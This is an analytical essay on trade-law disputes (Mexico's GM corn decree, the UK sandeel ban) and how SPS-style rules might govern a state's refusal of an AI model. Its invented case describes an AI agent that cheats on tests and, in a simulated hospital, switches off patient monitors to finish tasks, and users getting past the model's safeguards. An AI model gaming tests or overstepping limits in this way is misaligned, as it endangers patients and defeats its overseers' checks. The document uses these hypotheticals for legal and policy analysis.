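Governments have also promised in regional trade agreements to justify their health and environmental rules scientifically, and many of these agreements have their own tribunals. In December 2024 one such tribunal ruled against Mexico's restrictions on GM corn. In April 2025 a tribunal under another agreement partly upheld a British ban on fishing for sandeels, small fish that many North Sea seabirds eat. Neither agreement allows appeals, so the losing state could not block the ruling as it now can at the WTO.

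### Mexico's corn decree

Mexico is the largest foreign market for American corn, and bought $4.8 billion worth between January and October 2024, according to USTR's *United States Prevails USMCA Dispute Biotech Corn*. In February 2023, a Mexican presidential decree banned GM corn from dough and tortillas immediately, and told government agencies to replace it gradually in other foods and in animal feed. The instruction to the agencies was the bigger commercial threat, because Mexicans make tortillas mainly from white corn grown at home, while American farmers mostly sell them yellow corn for animal feed.

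The United States challenged both measures under the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020. The USMCA's chapter on health measures closely follows the SPS Agreement, including the duty to base measures on international standards or a risk assessment. This was the first dispute about health measures to reach a ruling under the agreement.

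Mexico argued that safety studies designed for other diets might miss harm from the GM corn itself, or from traces of glyphosate, a weedkiller that many GM varieties can survive. Mexicans eat corn every day, in far larger amounts than Americans do, and mostly as lightly processed dough. Mexico also wanted to protect its native corn. Farmers first domesticated the plant there and still grow about 60 native kinds, many of them in Indigenous communities, and pollen from GM plants can pass new genes to the native corn.

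The argument about diet is good in principle. WTO law on food risks covers harm from a substance as people actually consume it, and someone who eats ten times as many tortillas takes in ten times as much of whatever is in them. That is a reason to assess the risk for the Mexican diet, but the panel found that Mexico had no risk assessment that met the treaty's requirements. Mexico's position was also awkward because its own health regulator had approved dozens of kinds of GM corn for food. The EC had faced the same difficulty when it defended national bans on crops that its own authorities had approved.

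The panel ruled for the United States on all seven of its claims. Besides the missing risk assessment, it found that the measures did not rest on scientific principles, restricted trade more than necessary and broke the agreement's general rule against import bans.

The panel was more sympathetic to Mexico's concerns about native corn. It accepted that they were genuine and that Mexico was acting in good faith, and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment and talks with its partners. But the decree was poorly suited to keeping GM pollen out of native fields. Imported grain threatens native corn only if somebody plants it or spills it where it can grow, and the decree regulated the use of corn in cooking and animal feed. A Mexican court had already suspended commercial planting of GM corn in 2013.

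Mexico had 45 days to comply. If it had refused and the two governments had not agreed on another solution, the United States could have suspended trade benefits "of equivalent effect", as the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn* explained before the ruling. Mexico could then have asked the panel to reconvene if it thought the amount excessive.

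It did not come to that, because in early February 2025 Mexico declared the disputed parts of the decree without effect. Besides the ruling, Mexico faced pressure from President Trump, who a few days earlier had threatened 25% tariffs on Mexican goods for unrelated reasons. Giving up the tortilla ban also made little practical difference to Mexico, since most tortillas contained no imported corn.

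In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to require that corn grown in the country be free of genetic modification. Other uses of GM corn are still possible, but the authorities must evaluate them for threats to health, biosecurity and the country's heritage. American farmers can therefore keep selling grain to Mexico, but seed companies cannot sell GM corn there for planting. Europe's 2015 directive on GM crops makes much the same distinction between planting and imports. The amendment addresses the pollen problem far more directly than the decree did. Whether a planting ban would survive a USMCA challenge is unclear, because the United States had not challenged one in this case.

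### The ban on sandeel fishing

The sandeel dispute arose under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), which the United Kingdom and the EU concluded after Brexit. The TCA lets each side manage the fish in its own waters, provided it bases its measures on the "best available scientific advice". Each side must also have regard to nine principles, including a version of the precautionary principle and the principle that measures should be proportionate and non-discriminatory. Until June 2026, each side also had to give the other's boats full access to its waters.

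On 26 March 2024 the British government closed the English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, and the Scottish government closed all Scottish waters. They wanted to leave more food for seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish. The closures affected Danish boats most, and the EU challenged them in what Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) calls the first case decided under the TCA. The EU had spent years at the WTO defending its own caution against American demands for better science, but in this case it demanded better science from Britain, which defended its right to regulate.

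The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organization in The Hague, acted as registry for the case, and three arbitrators decided it. One of them, David Unterhalter, had been a member of the WTO's Appellate Body. Their decision, published as the Court's *Ruling* (2025), treats the ban as a single British measure in international law, but it judges the English and Scottish closures separately because the two governments had each held their own consultations, taken their own scientific advice and given their own reasons.

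For English waters, the advice came from three public bodies: Natural England, the fisheries science agency Cefas and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee. They used an updated North Sea model built with the software Ecopath with Ecosim. Such a model sorts the food web into groups, such as sandeels, predatory fish and seabirds. It uses estimates of what each group eats and how much of each group fishing removes to build a balanced picture of the sea at one point in time. It then simulates how each group would grow or shrink if fishing stopped.

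The EU alleged several flaws in this model, and each could matter to the result:

- **Fishing mortality**, the rate at which fishing kills the stock. A model that assumes heavier fishing than really takes place will exaggerate the gain from stopping it.
- **The age and size of sandeels.** If birds and boats take fish of different sizes, they compete less than a model with a single group of sandeels would imply.
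- **The grouping of seabirds.** Some species depend on sandeels much more than others do.
- **Where the predators feed.** Closing a fishing ground far from any colony may do little for birds that hunt near their nests.

The EU relied on criticisms like these and did not run a rival model. Britain argued that the lack of a rival model was enough to defeat the claim. The arbitrators disagreed, and said a state can challenge scientific advice in two ways. It can point to better advice, or to evidence that would have led to better advice. It can also show that the advice is so faulty in itself that it could not be the best available. A state that takes the second route does not need its own ecosystem model, but the faults must be "very clear" and the advice "irredeemably flawed".

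The arbitrators also held that scientific advice must be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. They took "best" to mean the best of the advice available. They read "available" a little more broadly than Britain wanted, to include advice that a government could reasonably have obtained at the time. Under the TCA, the advice should come principally from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science body with a role somewhat like that of Codex in food disputes, but both sides accepted that a government could also use its national scientists.

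Both closures passed this test, and the arbitrators found that neither discriminated against EU boats. Britain had also argued that precaution would justify the ban even if the science was inadequate, but it did not need this fallback because it won on the science. It admitted that a government could not rely on precaution in good faith after deciding not to seek readily available information, which was roughly Japan's position in the dispute over its fruit varieties.

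To assess proportionality, the arbitrators weighed each closure's benefits against its costs and considered whether a milder alternative was available. They found that the closure of English waters violated the principle of proportionality and therefore also broke the promise of full access. They upheld the Scottish closure in full.

The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* describes the fault as a "procedural error" and maintains that Britain has no legal obligation to reopen English waters. That is partly fair, because the arbitrators were examining how each government had reached its decision, but the error also deprived EU boats of access that the treaty had promised them. The British government undertook to comply, and the European Commission expected it to outline its measures within 30 days, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog reported. In May 2025 the two sides agreed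 to extend access to each other's waters until 2038, so the conflict between access and conservation will last well beyond the original deadline.

### How the two tests compare with the WTO's

The Mexican corn case suggests that a tribunal can apply the SPS test almost unchanged under another treaty. The sandeel case is more informative because its treaty is worded differently and requires different evidence.

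Both agreements leave the level of protection to each state. Britain and the EU agreed that either could aim for a high level of environmental protection, and the arbitrators said it was not their role to determine that level. The USMCA panel faulted the basis for Mexico's measures but did not tell Mexico how much risk to accept.

The TCA is stricter about evidence than the SPS Agreement in one way. A WTO member may rely on a respectable minority of scientists, but under the TCA a complaining state can win by showing that better advice was available. It is therefore risky for a government to choose a minority view merely because it supports the policy the government already wants. The TCA is more relaxed in another way, because it does not require a risk assessment with set elements. The two sides also agreed that a government may weigh other relevant factors together with the science.

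The timing of the evidence also matters more under the TCA. WTO law lets a state defend a ban with a risk assessment its officials never considered, but the sandeel arbitrators held that each closure had to be justified by the advice it was based on. Scotland could not rely on English advice it had not used, and faults in that advice did not count against it. A government that imposed a ban before looking for the science would probably struggle to defend it under this approach, which seems a better rule for new decisions.

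On deference, the TCA requires arbitrators to make "an objective assessment of the matter", a phrase from the WTO's dispute rules. In practice, the sandeel arbitrators made it hard to challenge a model for flaws in the model itself. One exaggerated range of probabilities was enough to invalidate Australia's analysis of apples, so Britain seems to have had more latitude over its science than Australia did.

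The UK had less latitude over its policy than it would have had before a WTO panel, which does not ask whether a state's chosen level of protection is worth the cost. The sandeel arbitrators weighed the costs of each closure against its benefits because the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) refers to proportionality. Critics who think that WTO panels interfere too much with political choices would presumably object even more to this weighing, although the remedy was mild.

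Both disputes were also quick by WTO standards. The United States requested formal consultations with Mexico on 2 June 2023 and had its ruling eighteen and a half months later. The first hormones case took about as long to reach a panel report, so the Mexican case saved time only after the ruling, because there was no appeal and no fifteen-month period for compliance. The EU requested consultations over sandeels on 16 April 2024, and the arbitrators ruled on 28 April 2025, less than five months after the EU filed its main written submission. It must have helped that they had only one fish and two closures to consider, far less than the panel on GM crops.

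### In what sense a WTO ruling is a precedent

International tribunals have no general rule of binding precedent like the one that makes lower courts in England or the United States follow the earlier decisions of higher ones. An adopted WTO report binds only the states in that dispute, and only for that dispute. Under the WTO's founding treaty, only the members acting together can adopt an interpretation that binds all of them.

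In practice, WTO rulings carry weight in later disputes. In a 1996 case about Japanese taxes on spirits, the Appellate Body said that adopted reports create legitimate expectations and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. In a 2008 dispute over stainless steel, it added that panels should answer the same legal question in the same way unless they have "cogent reasons" to do otherwise. The United States objected that this turned the Appellate Body's opinions into binding precedent without the members' consent, which became one of its reasons for blocking new judges. Following earlier rulings does help governments prepare their cases. New Zealand could challenge Australia's apple rules knowing roughly what a risk assessment had to contain, because the salmon ruling had already explained it.

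A tribunal outside the WTO does not have to follow WTO rulings unless its own treaty says so. Article 516 of the TCA comes fairly close. It requires anyone interpreting the part of the agreement on trade and fisheries to take into account, though not necessarily to follow, relevant interpretations in adopted WTO reports. Britain and the EU both cited WTO rulings but disagreed about how useful they were. The arbitrators decided that they could consider both WTO law and the law of the sea. Both sides belonged to all the treaties concerned, so the arbitrators did not face the problem that the panel on GM crops had faced with the Cartagena Protocol.

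The arbitrators drew selectively on WTO case law. Both sides accepted that a measure can be "based on" scientific advice without conforming to it, as long as there is a rational or objective relationship between the two. The Appellate Body read the phrase in essentially the same way in the first hormones case. The arbitrators' idea of sound scientific advice resembles the one in the Appellate Body's 2008 hormones report, which the EU had filed among its legal authorities, but they derived it from the ordinary meaning of the words, a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries and the TCA's reference to ICES.

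In the sandeels case, the EU relied on the WTO's prima facie rule for the burden of proof, citing a 1997 Appellate Body ruling about wool shirts. Britain answered that the EU had to prove its claims outright. The arbitrators did not rule on whether the WTO's rule applied, because they found enough evidence to decide the facts under either approach.

Article 516 covers only panel and appeal reports that WTO members have adopted, along with arbitration awards under the WTO's dispute rules. A TCA tribunal therefore has no duty to consider a panel report that the losing state has appealed "into the void", though it could still follow any reasoning it found persuasive. Article 516 would cover awards under the MPIA, the substitute for appeals.

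## How a dispute over refusing an AI model would run under SPS rules

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI models, because its definition of an SPS measure is limited to risks from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A state that refuses a model because it could help someone spread a crop disease might argue that it is protecting its plants from that disease. But this would stretch the definition a long way, and the argument would not cover a refusal based on cyberattacks or the fear that people will lose control of a model.

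### The trade rules that apply today

Two other WTO agreements fit a dispute over an AI model more closely than the SPS rules do. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers product requirements and the procedures for checking that products meet them. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those a company supplies to customers abroad over a network. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, under both agreements.

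Which agreement applies may depend on how customers get the model. A car or a robot with a model inside it is clearly a product. A model hosted in one country and used over the internet from another looks more like a service. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify when anyone can download them. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, the trade lawyer da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) treats it as an open question whether AI fits the TBT Agreement. Some scholars doubt that existing trade law covers AI at all.

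The classification matters because GATS is the weaker of the two. A state owes foreign companies market access and equal treatment only in the service sectors it has agreed to open, and it may attach limits even there. If it never opened the relevant sector, few GATS rules would stop it from refusing a foreign model, as long as it did not favour one foreign country's companies over another's.

Neither the TBT Agreement nor GATS has an equivalent of Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, which requires states to base their measures on a risk assessment. Under the TBT Agreement, a product rule may not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and scientific information is one factor in assessing the risks. GATS lets a state defend a restriction as necessary to protect life or health. A state with no risk assessment would struggle to show that its refusal was necessary, but the lack of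 one would not in itself be a breach, unlike in the dispute over Europe's beef ban.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how a WTO panel would test necessity. It would consider

- how important the public interest behind the measure is,
- how much the measure contributes to it,
- how far the measure restricts trade, and
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

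The test comes partly from a 2005 ruling about American restrictions on online gambling, which foreign companies supplied across the border much as AI companies now supply models. Trager and colleagues think that well-designed controls on AI would probably pass, because the dangers are grave and the controls would follow internationally agreed standards. A state that refused a model on its own judgement could rely only on the gravity of the dangers. The panel would also consider how important the state's aim was, whereas an SPS panel takes the state's level of protection as given.

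Governments discuss the trade effects of AI rules in the WTO's TBT Committee, which works much like the SPS Committee. By 2024 various countries had notified the TBT Committee of AI measures, according to da Fonseca Azevedo. In October 2025 the committee prepared sessions on critical and emerging technologies, including AI (WTO, *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade*, 2025). At its hundredth meeting, in November 2026, members discussed 79 trade concerns of all kinds. The sessions on new subjects there dealt with 3D printing and data standards (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026).

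da Fonseca Azevedo sees potential for the WTO to do more about AI, because it has binding rules and a dispute procedure, while most international texts on AI state only principles. That advantage has shrunk now that a losing state can appeal to a tribunal with no members. The committee still functions, and a government that wants to know why another country's AI rule demands a particular test can ask there. It cannot get a decision.

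### What an AI approval standard might require

During 2026, governments and companies proposed parts of an AI approval standard. In September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate common standards. They also called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

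A twenty-first country had joined by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets without the United States and China, but the models they judged would mostly come from countries that had not agreed to those conditions.

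Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call in November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains both the text and the list of signatories. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods and results.

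The Paris Call could therefore produce something like the shared scientific record that the expert committee on food additives provides for Codex. But it commits its signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government may still recognize different standards. If one approved a model and another refused it, both could be keeping their promises. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call includes a way to settle disputes between states.

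Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed national legislation. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law built on five principles:

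1. requirements to assess risks,
2. testing and auditing,
3. evaluators embedded in the companies,
4. speed limits, to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and
5. control over the pace at which the most advanced models develop.

None of the five deals with disputes between states. Amodei's earlier plan, from September, also called for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, but a law of this kind would mainly govern one country's companies. It would still matter abroad because a state that assesses every model before release has records it can show a foreign regulator.

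There may also be more than one international standard. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. The SPS Agreement avoids competition between standards by naming three bodies whose standards count. An AI treaty would need to do the same, and choosing the bodies could be as contentious as the Codex vote on hormones.

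An older proposal, from Trager and colleagues, relies directly on trade. They suggested an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. A country would qualify by adopting minimum standards and showing that it could enforce them, for example by requiring a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Other states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might withhold specialized chips from those countries. The proposal is partly modeled on civil aviation, where the United States can stop a country's airlines from operating on its territory if that country does not meet international safety standards.

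One version of the plan would make these import bans a condition of certification. Sanctions usually fail because each state hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this version they would be automatic, and states would have to act to avoid imposing them. But the stakes of each certification decision would also be much higher, because a state that lost its certificate could lose sales of every product with AI in it, even if only one of its companies had been careless. Trager and colleagues assume that the WTO may have to judge the import bans. It could rule on whether a ban was necessary, but it has no rule defining a competent AI regulator.

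### An invented case

Everything in this case is invented, including the treaty. State A and State B have joined an agreement that copies the SPS rules but applies them to serious harm from frontier models. There is no agreed standard for testing the models. A company in A has developed Model M, an agent that carries out long tasks on customers' computers with little supervision. A's regulator has tested and approved it.

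B also requires approval before sale. After 26 months its regulator refuses M because the model might disable hospital equipment while trying to finish a task, and because criminals might use it to break into power companies. A complains that the refusal is unlawful. B defends it with three pieces of evidence:

- a survey in which many AI researchers said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe,
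- published test results in which M cheated in 5% of runs, and
- an experiment by three university scientists, who gave M maintenance tasks on a simulated hospital network.

A replies with its own regulator's assessment, which found the risk acceptable. It also points out that B has approved Model N, a domestic model that cheated in 9% of runs on the same test.

### Whether B may be so strict

B's law allows a model only if it creates no more than "a very low risk each year" of serious harm to life or essential services. A would probably lose any argument about this wording, because B can choose its own level of protection and "very low" was precise enough for Australia in the salmon dispute. B also wrote the law before M existed, so a panel would have little reason to suspect that B had invented the level to win the case.

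A would have a better chance if the law had said only that AI must be "safe and trustworthy". A panel could find that wording too vague to apply and infer B's level of protection from the measures B applies. A would then argue that Model N shows how much risk B really accepts.

An international standard would not necessarily settle the dispute in A's favor. Even if the signatories of the Paris Call agreed on one, the new treaty recognized it, and M met it, B could still apply a stricter standard and refuse M, as countries can with Codex standards. But B would need to support its refusal with a risk assessment, either its own or one done by others.

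### Whether B has assessed the right risk

A has to make a prima facie case that no proper risk assessment supports the refusal. It can begin by asking B for its reasons. If B had only the survey, A would probably win.

The survey is too general, like the cancer monographs in the hormones dispute. It shows that informed people are worried about advanced AI, but it does not cover M, the safeguards its company has added, or the work that people in B would give it. An individual expert's estimate that M had a 10% chance of causing a disaster would be little better as evidence unless the expert had studied M. Lucier's estimate of the cancer risk from treated beef failed partly for this reason.

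The researchers' general fear does not distinguish one model from another. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully a company trains its model, how well it can look inside the model and what safeguards it adds. If that is right, a regulator has to examine M. This may seem too harsh on B, because many of those researchers fear a harm that nobody can study before it happens, but B could still use a survey to help explain why it chose a strict level of protection.

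Tests of the particular model are much closer to what the treaty requires. Suppose the test that B cites covered twenty AI agents, and the best cheated in 1% of runs and the worst in 60%. A regulator could learn very little about any one agent from the average, which is a good argument for the specificity rule.

Even so, a cheating rate does not measure harm. An agent that fakes a test result to finish a programming task has cheated, but it has not hurt anyone. To get from M's 5% to a risk for hospitals, B needs several more figures:

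| Step (invented figures) | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year on hospital systems in B | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks in which M cheats | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of those that disable vital equipment | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Equipment disabled | 100 times a year | Once a year |
| Share of those that staff notice too late | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Serious failures | 10 a year | 1 every 10 years |

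Both columns use the same cheating rate. The result depends on how often cheating disables something important, which a test of cheating does not measure. If B's officials simply assumed one in 500, a panel would ask how they arrived at that figure, much as the apples panel did with Australia's estimates, and B would probably lose.

The university experiment fills this gap. The scientists ran M 40,000 times on routine maintenance. It cheated in 2,000 runs, and in four of those, or one in 500, it switched off patient monitors to get the job done. Four events are not many, and the hospital was simulated, so B would have to explain why the result applies to real ones. But the study concerns this model, this kind of work and this kind of harm. With it, B probably has a risk assessment for hospitals.

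For power companies, B has only the survey and the cheating rate, and neither deals with criminals. Its argument about break-ins would therefore fail for lack of evidence, as Europe's argument about careless injections did in 1998. Useful evidence would include a trial in which people with modest skills attack a copy of a power company's network, some with M's help and some without. B could also test how easily users get around M's safeguards. If M's developer published the model's weights, users might remove those safeguards, a danger that the developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledged.

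All this assumes that the treaty uses the SPS definition of risk assessment for food, which requires evaluating the *potential* for harm. Under the definition for pests, B would have to evaluate the *likelihood* of harm under the different conditions it might impose. The drafters would find it hard to choose between the two. Almost any capable model could conceivably help someone do damage, which is a reason to use the stricter test of likelihood. But regulators have far less experience of AI agents in hospitals than of insects in orchards, so a duty to estimate likelihood might make it nearly impossible to refuse a new model.

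### When most scientists disagree with B

Suppose A's regulator and most independent specialists think that the three scientists made their simulated hospital too fragile. B may still rely on the scientists' work if it is respectable science and B reasons from it coherently. B probably wins on these facts. The panel should not ask its own experts whether they would have approved M.

A's best reply would be to challenge the experiment's method. If the scientists had given M permissions that no hospital would grant, or counted harmless restarts as failures, the study might not qualify as sound science. Toxicologists can tell a panel what a proper residue study looks like, but researchers who test AI agents have had much less time to agree on methods. The common evaluation framework that the Paris Call's signatories promised would give a panel an accepted procedure to compare the experiment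 with, even if the framework never set a pass mark.

The panel could also have trouble finding impartial advisers, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or for the institutes that advise governments. No one who helped A's regulator assess M should advise the panel, for the same reason that former members of the food additives committee should not have judged a challenge to its conclusions.

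### If B calls the refusal provisional

B's case on power companies is weak, so B might divide its refusal as Europe divided its hormone ban. The refusal would be permanent for the risk to hospitals and provisional for the risk of cyberattacks, where B would argue that the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment.

A would point to its own regulator's assessment. If A had already tested whether M helps attackers, that would be strong evidence that such an assessment is possible. B would need a reason to doubt that assessment, such as a new method of getting past M's safeguards that A had not tested. B could not rely on the fact that scientists do not fully understand how large models work. That uncertainty applies to every model and may last for decades, while the treaty's test is whether anyone can adequately assess M.

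B also needs some indication of danger. Suppose testers in B had used the new method to get M to write a working attack on the software that power companies use. That would be enough to justify a temporary refusal, even though it would not establish how much M would help a criminal. B would probably win this part of the dispute at first, provided it had limited the refusal to what the information supported.

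B would meet its duties, and keep winning, if it commissioned the trial with the copied network, asked the company for access and set a date for review, even if the results came slowly. If it did nothing for two years, it would lose, as Japan did over fruit varieties. The company might refuse to cooperate, and B could not count on the Paris Call to get access, because the developers who signed it agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate". B could make access a condition of approval.

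### Twenty-six months

The delay claim is separate from the scientific dispute. B's regulator spent five months testing M and six waiting for the company to answer questions. It did nothing for the other fifteen months because B's parliament was debating a law on who pays when an AI system causes damage.

A would probably win on those fifteen months. The EC lost the same argument over GM crops, when it delayed approvals while waiting for new labelling rules. B could have approved M on condition that the company took out insurance. The five months of testing would not count against B, and neither would the six months of unanswered questions if those questions concerned M's safety.

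The victory would be small, because the ruling would not require B to approve M and the company would receive no compensation for its lost sales. By the time of the ruling, the company would probably be selling a newer model.

### B's treatment of its own model

B approved Model N although it cheated more often than M did, so A could also invoke the consistency rule. B has a good reason for treating N differently if N can only answer questions and draft letters, because its cheating then does not put patient monitors at risk, but not if N does the same maintenance work as M. B could say that nobody had run the hospital experiment on N, but that would weaken its case, because a regulator worried about hospitals should have asked for one.

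A would also have to show discrimination or disguised protection, which a panel would judge from the circumstances. Suppose B's officials had recommended approving M with conditions in a draft, but after N's maker complained about foreign competition, they refused it in the final decision without explaining why. This would closely resemble the salmon dispute, and A would probably win. If B had refused other models from its own companies after similar experiments, its position would be closer to Europe's in the hormones dispute. The decision on N might then look careless but not protectionist, and B would probably win on this point.

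A could make a related claim with less to prove. The rules on approval procedures require B to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods. If B processed N's application in four months and required half as much information, A could challenge that difference in treatment without showing that B accepts more risk from one model than from the other.

Winning on consistency would not necessarily get M into B, because B could put N through the hospital experiment and withdraw N's approval if N failed. A government really worried about hospitals might be content to do that. It would be harder for a government that had refused M to protect N's maker.

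### Whether something milder would be enough

A proposes that B admit M on condition that hospitals also run a second program that checks each of M's commands and blocks any that would switch off vital equipment. This is plainly less restrictive than a refusal, and the program exists. A still has to prove that the program would reduce the risk to the very low level B accepts.

A submits 3,000 test runs with the checking program, in which M never disabled a monitor. This sounds convincing, but M disabled a monitor only once in every 10,000 runs without the program. A test of 3,000 runs would probably have found nothing even if the program had no effect. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 runs, that gives

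3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000,

which is ten times worse than the rate without the program. To show that the program reduces the rate to below one in 100,000, A would need about 300,000 clean runs.

A would therefore probably lose on its current evidence, as Canada did when nobody could tell which treatment of salmon would meet Australia's level of protection. But A could repair its case more easily than Canada could. Testers can run a simulated hospital 300,000 times without harming a patient, though the runs cost money and must still resemble real work. If B refused to let A's testers use the simulation that B's scientists had built, a panel might reasonably hold that against B.

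The checking program does nothing about criminals, who would not install it. To address that danger, A might suggest that the company verify its customers' identities and watch for attacks. These conditions could work while M runs on the company's own computers, because the company can cut off a customer who misuses it. They would be of little use if M's weights were public. B would then have a much stronger argument that no condition short of refusal could achieve its level of protection. But A could reply that refusal may not achieve that level either, since anyone in B could probably download the model anyway.

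## Where AI differs from food and crops

Europe's beef ban kept hormone-treated meat away from Europeans regardless of what Americans ate. Refusing an AI model protects people this way against only some dangers. In the invented dispute, State B's refusal keeps Model M out of B's hospitals, so M cannot switch off patient monitors there. The refusal does much less to protect B's power companies, because a criminal in State A, where M is on sale, can use M to attack them over the internet.

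Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers recommend international agreements partly because no state can contain harm from AI within its borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, likewise concludes that no country can escape AI's risks and that countries struggle to constrain them alone.

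B therefore needs a way to complain that A approved M too readily. SPS law doesn't provide one, because it deals with states that are too strict at their own borders.

### Complaining that another state is too lax

Suppose A's regulator approved M after nine days. It tested whether M would endanger hospitals in A but did not consider power companies in other countries. B now brings the case under the same invented treaty that applies the SPS rules to AI.

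| SPS rule | A challenges B's refusal | B challenges A's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | B may be as strict as it likes | A may be as lax as it likes |
| Risk assessment | B must have one to support the refusal | A needs one only for its restrictions, and it need cover only harm in A |
| Least restrictive measure | B must use a milder measure if one would work | A has no duty to use a stricter one |
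| Insufficient evidence | B may act provisionally | A may act provisionally but need not |
| Approval procedures | B must not be too slow | A may be as quick as it likes |
| Retaliation | Equivalent to A's lost exports | B has lost no exports, so it gets nothing |

The consistency rule would not help State B either. B might show that State A had rejected a less dangerous model than M, but it would also have to show discrimination or disguised protectionism, and approving M restricts nobody's trade.

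B might invoke Article 3.1, which requires states to base their measures on international standards and makes an express exception for stricter measures but not for weaker ones. A measure weaker than the international standard could arguably break that rule. But the agreement covers only measures that may affect international trade, and a state that does not regulate a product may have no measure to challenge.

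The right to choose a level of protection causes a deeper problem. Europe and the United States could each have the level they wanted because their shoppers ate different beef. A and B cannot do so if the same disaster would reach both. Suppose ten states each approve one model, and each model has an independent 0.5% chance per year of causing a disaster that affects every country. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

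1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A state that would accept only 0.1% faces this risk even if it approves nothing itself.

If a new treaty gave B a claim, a panel could review A's assessment much as it would review B's, but the treaty would also have to require A to assess the harm to B.

### A common minimum

States could agree on a minimum level of safety and leave each state free to require more. A would have to show that M met the minimum before approving it, and B could still refuse M under a stricter standard if it had a risk assessment. The minimum would be used to judge whether a state is too lax, whereas a Codex standard is used to judge whether a state is too strict, and a state that follows it is presumed not to be.

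Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of roughly this kind. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation would face rigorous oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A threshold based on computation would make some disputes easy, since a tribunal can count operations without judging any science. Choosing the number is harder, and in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the first threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months. Governments cannot renegotiate a treaty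 that often, so they would have to let a technical body update the number, much as they leave food standards to Codex.

The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger, so the minimum standard would need further requirements for models above the threshold. These could include testing for named dangers, admitting outside auditors and informing other governments. A panel could check whether these steps were taken without deciding how dangerous a model is, just as the panel on GM crops ruled on delays in approval without ruling on whether the crops were safe.

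But A could take every step and still approve a model that endangers everyone. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit the risk that one state may impose on others, and a tribunal would sometimes have to rule that a government had accepted too much risk. In the SPS disputes, tribunals avoided choosing a state's level of protection. Governments that resented losing a case about beef may be slow to accept such a ruling about their most valuable technology. The limit also would not bind a state that stayed outside the treaty.

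### The duty to prevent harm abroad

General international law already forbids states to let serious harm cross their borders, whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The rule has since become a duty of due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm abroad but does not break the rule merely because harm occurs.

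The International Court of Justice later applied this duty to an approval. In 2006 Argentina complained to the Court that Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river between them. In 2010 the Court held that Uruguay should have notified Argentina and negotiated before authorizing the mills. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. But Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, so the mill stayed open.

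B would probably have a good argument under this duty if A had never considered harm abroad or warned B. Its argument would be much weaker if A had studied the danger to foreign power companies, required safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. A could also reply that the duty grew out of physical pollution, and that criminal misuse of software is different.

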